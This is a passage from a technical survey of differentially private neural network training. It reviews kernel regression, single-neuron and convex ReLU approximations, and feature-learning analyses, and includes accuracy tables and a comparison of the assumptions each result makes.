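One can also work with the kernel directly instead of training the network. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy Mechanisms in Neural Tangent Kernel Regression*, did this for a two-layer network whose units square their inputs. At infinite width, the kernel for inputs x and x′ is proportional to ⟨x, x′⟩², so the model is a quadratic function of the input. Their method adds noise to the kernel matrix while keeping its eigenvalues nonnegative, and separately adds noise to the training inputs used for prediction. They bounded the difference between the private prediction and the ordinary kernel prediction, and tested the method on CIFAR-10.

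Their privacy guarantee is much weaker than the usual one. It treats two data sets as neighbours only if they differ in one record, with the same label and inputs that are a limited distance apart. It therefore hides small changes to a photograph, but not the photograph's label or whether a very different photograph was in its place.

### Labels that come from a small network

Another way to restrict the labels is to assume that a network of the same kind produced them. In *Differentially Private Non-convex Learning for Multi-layer Neural Networks*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2023) start with a single neuron with weights w and activation function σ, which outputs σ(⟨w, x⟩) for an input x. They assume that the average label for every x equals σ(⟨w*, x⟩) for some unknown weights w*.

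The squared loss is still nonconvex, and its gradient contains the slope of σ, which can be close to zero. Suppose σ is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the label is 1, and ⟨w, x⟩ = −10 for an input of length 1. The prediction is almost 0, far from the label, but the gradient has length of only about 0.00009. Shen and colleagues drop the slope and train with (σ(⟨w, x⟩) − y) · x, which has length of about 1 here. If σ never decreases, this expression is the gradient of a convex function. Under the assumption about the labels, that function and the expected squared loss have the same minimiser w*, and the excess squared loss is at most 2G times the excess of the convex function, where G is the steepest slope of σ.

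For inputs of length at most 1 and bounded activations such as the sigmoid, the excess population risk is of order

1/√n + min((nε)^(−2/3), √rank/(nε)),

up to logarithms. For ReLU, the number of parameters replaces the rank of the data. The same trick helps when a ReLU neuron outputs zero for a record with a positive label. The squared loss then has zero gradient, but the modified gradient still raises the output.

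If the labels do not follow a neuron, the minimisers no longer coincide. It is then NP-hard in general, with or without privacy, to find a ReLU neuron whose loss is even within a constant factor of the lowest possible. For inputs from certain well-behaved distributions, Shen and colleagues achieve a loss of at most a constant times the lowest possible loss, plus α, using about d^1.5/(εα) + d/α² records. For d = 1,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, that is about 400,000 records, ignoring constants and logarithms.

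The method extends to networks with one hidden layer because that layer can be written as a linear function of fixed kernel features plus a small error. For k sigmoid units, the number of records needed is of order (kC/α)^(2C)/ε², where C is an unspecified constant. With k = 10, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, this expression equals 10,000 if C = 1 and about 7 × 10¹⁴ if C = 3.

### Replacing a ReLU network with a convex problem

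A ReLU unit with weights u is on for the records with ⟨u, x⟩ ≥ 0 and off for the rest. Once the records that switch it on are fixed, its output is linear in u. In 2020, Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen used this to rewrite the training of a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network as a convex problem with the same minimum. The convex problem has a separate set of weights for every possible on–off pattern. For CIFAR-10, their bound on the number of patterns is about 10⁵⁰⁶⁰.

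Romijnders and Koskela (2024), in *Convex Approximation of Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Hidden State Differential Privacy*, made a private version with a small random sample of patterns. They draw P random vectors uᵢ, keep them fixed, and train only the weights vᵢ in

g(x) = Σ 1(⟨uᵢ, x⟩ ≥ 0) · ⟨vᵢ, x⟩,

where each indicator is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In a ReLU network, one vector determines both when a unit is on and what it outputs. Here uᵢ does the first job and vᵢ the second. The exact convex problem also requires the two to be consistent, but that constraint depends on the data, so they dropped it. The result is a generalised linear model, for which clipping preserves convexity. With a regulariser it is also strongly convex, so a last-iterate privacy analysis applies.

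The experiments compared DP-SGD on a two-layer ReLU network with two methods on the convex model: DP-SGD with the usual composition analysis, and NoisyCGD. NoisyCGD cycles through fixed batches of 1,000 records and publishes only the final model. Fixed batches are easier to implement than random ones, whose sizes vary. All methods ran for 400 passes over the data, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

The last-iterate theorem requires a step size below 2/β. The main NoisyCGD experiments did not enforce this, so the theorem does not establish the ε reported for them. A supplementary experiment enforced it by rescaling every image to length 5 and using 64 random patterns. On average, about half the patterns are on for a given image, which makes β about 400 and limits the step size to about 0.005. The table shows the test accuracies from that experiment.

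| Method | MNIST, ε = 1.33 | MNIST, ε = 4.76 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1.33 | CIFAR-10, ε = 4.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, DP-SGD | 91.2% | 93.4% | 41.7% | 46.4% |
| Convex model, DP-SGD | 92.5% | 94.5% | 41.5% | 45.3% |
| Convex model, NoisyCGD | 91.0% | 93.2% | 41.7% | 45.0% |

The convex model's accuracy is within about 1.5 points of the ReLU network's, so at this size a nonconvex loss helps little under privacy. But a two-layer network on raw pixels is a weak baseline for CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 in the previous section reached 82% accuracy without clipping or noise.

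Romijnders and Koskela also prove that the training loss is of order 1/(√n · ε) for random Gaussian inputs and arbitrary labels if the gradients have a fixed bound. The gradients cannot keep a fixed bound for random labels as n grows, because the loss would then fall below what the 73% limit allows. The theorem uses so many patterns that the squared length of a record's features is of order n log n. A record with an error of 1 then has a gradient of length about √(n log n), so the bound on the loss no longer shrinks as n grows.

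### Learning features

The methods above that use a kernel or random patterns train a linear model on features fixed in advance. In an ordinary network, the hidden layers also learn, for example by becoming sensitive to edges or shapes that help with the task. To study this learning, theorists choose simple artificial data and track what each hidden unit responds to.

*Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses records made of two patches. One patch contains the signal, a fixed vector μ for one class and −μ for the other. The second patch is Gaussian noise, independent of the class and perpendicular to μ. The important quantity is N, the typical length of the noise patch divided by the length of μ.

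The network has one hidden layer of convolutional filters, m for each class, and each filter is applied to both patches of the input. The output weights are fixed. The activation is a smoothed ReLU that grows like z^q for small positive inputs z, with q at least 3, and is linear above a threshold. Training uses full-batch gradient descent, with or without Gaussian noise in each step.

The filters start with responses near zero, where the activation is almost flat, and a response grows faster as it gets larger. The signal appears in all n records, whereas each noise patch appears in only one but is N times longer. In the curved part of the activation, responses to the noise patches grow faster than responses to the signal if N is larger than about n^(1/q). The network then memorises the noise patches, the training loss approaches zero, and learning stops before the filters respond to the signal.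 Shi and colleagues prove that the error on new records is at least 11% in this case.

Noise added for privacy pushes some of the responses past the threshold, where the activation is a straight line. The network can then learn the signal as long as N is below about √n, and if training stops early enough, its error on new records is at most 1%. With n = 1,000 and q = 3, private training therefore generalises better than non-private training when N is between about 10 and 32, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both methods generalise well when N is below that range and badly when it is far above it.

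In simulations with 1,000 records of 2,000 numbers per patch and m = 100, the accuracy on new records followed this pattern.

| N | Gradient descent | With added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 13 | 95% | 100% |
| 22 | 75% | 95% |

The improvement comes from the noise itself, so nonprivate training could add the same noise. The noise in the simulations also gives little privacy. Shi and colleagues' formula gives ε ≈ 42 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for 100 steps at N = 22. The formula relies on the lengths of records in the artificial data, because the algorithm does not clip. The theorem for training without noise also needs extremely long records. With q = 3, each patch needs at least about m⁶n⁴ numbers, which is 10²⁴ for the simulated network.

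*Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for noisy gradient descent on a similar network, whose activation is max(0, z)^q with q above 2. As Shi and colleagues summarise it, private training needs a stronger signal than nonprivate training, and the memorisation seen in nonprivate training often persists in private training. The results may differ because this activation never becomes a straight line.

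An ordinary ReLU has slope 1 for every positive input, so it has no flat region that noise could help the signal escape. It is also harder to analyse. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) explains that earlier proofs follow the few filters that learn fastest, which works only if those filters come to dominate the rest. They do when the ReLU is raised to a power above 2, but not with an ordinary ReLU, so the paper tracks the network's outputs instead.

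### Distance from networks in use

The results differ in how much of a practical network they cover.

| Result | Hidden layers | Width | Assumptions about the data or loss | Main difference from networks in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menart and colleagues, KL condition | Any | Any | Smooth or weakly convex loss, KL condition near the start | Nobody has verified the condition for large private models |
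| Shen and colleagues, tangent kernel | Any | Very large | Tangent model fits the labels | Features stay fixed |
| Gu and colleagues, kernel regression | One | Large | Bounded inputs | Squaring units, and privacy only for small changes to inputs |
| Shen and colleagues, single neuron | None | One neuron | Labels follow a neuron | No hidden layer |
| Shen and colleagues, sigmoid network | One | k units | Labels follow such a network | Kernel features replace the hidden layer |
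| Romijnders and Koskela, convex model | One | 64 patterns in the experiment | Random inputs and bounded gradients, for the accuracy theorem | On–off patterns stay fixed |
| Shi and colleagues, convolutional network | One | At least logarithmic in n | One signal direction plus Gaussian noise | Extremely long records, no clipping, fixed output weights |
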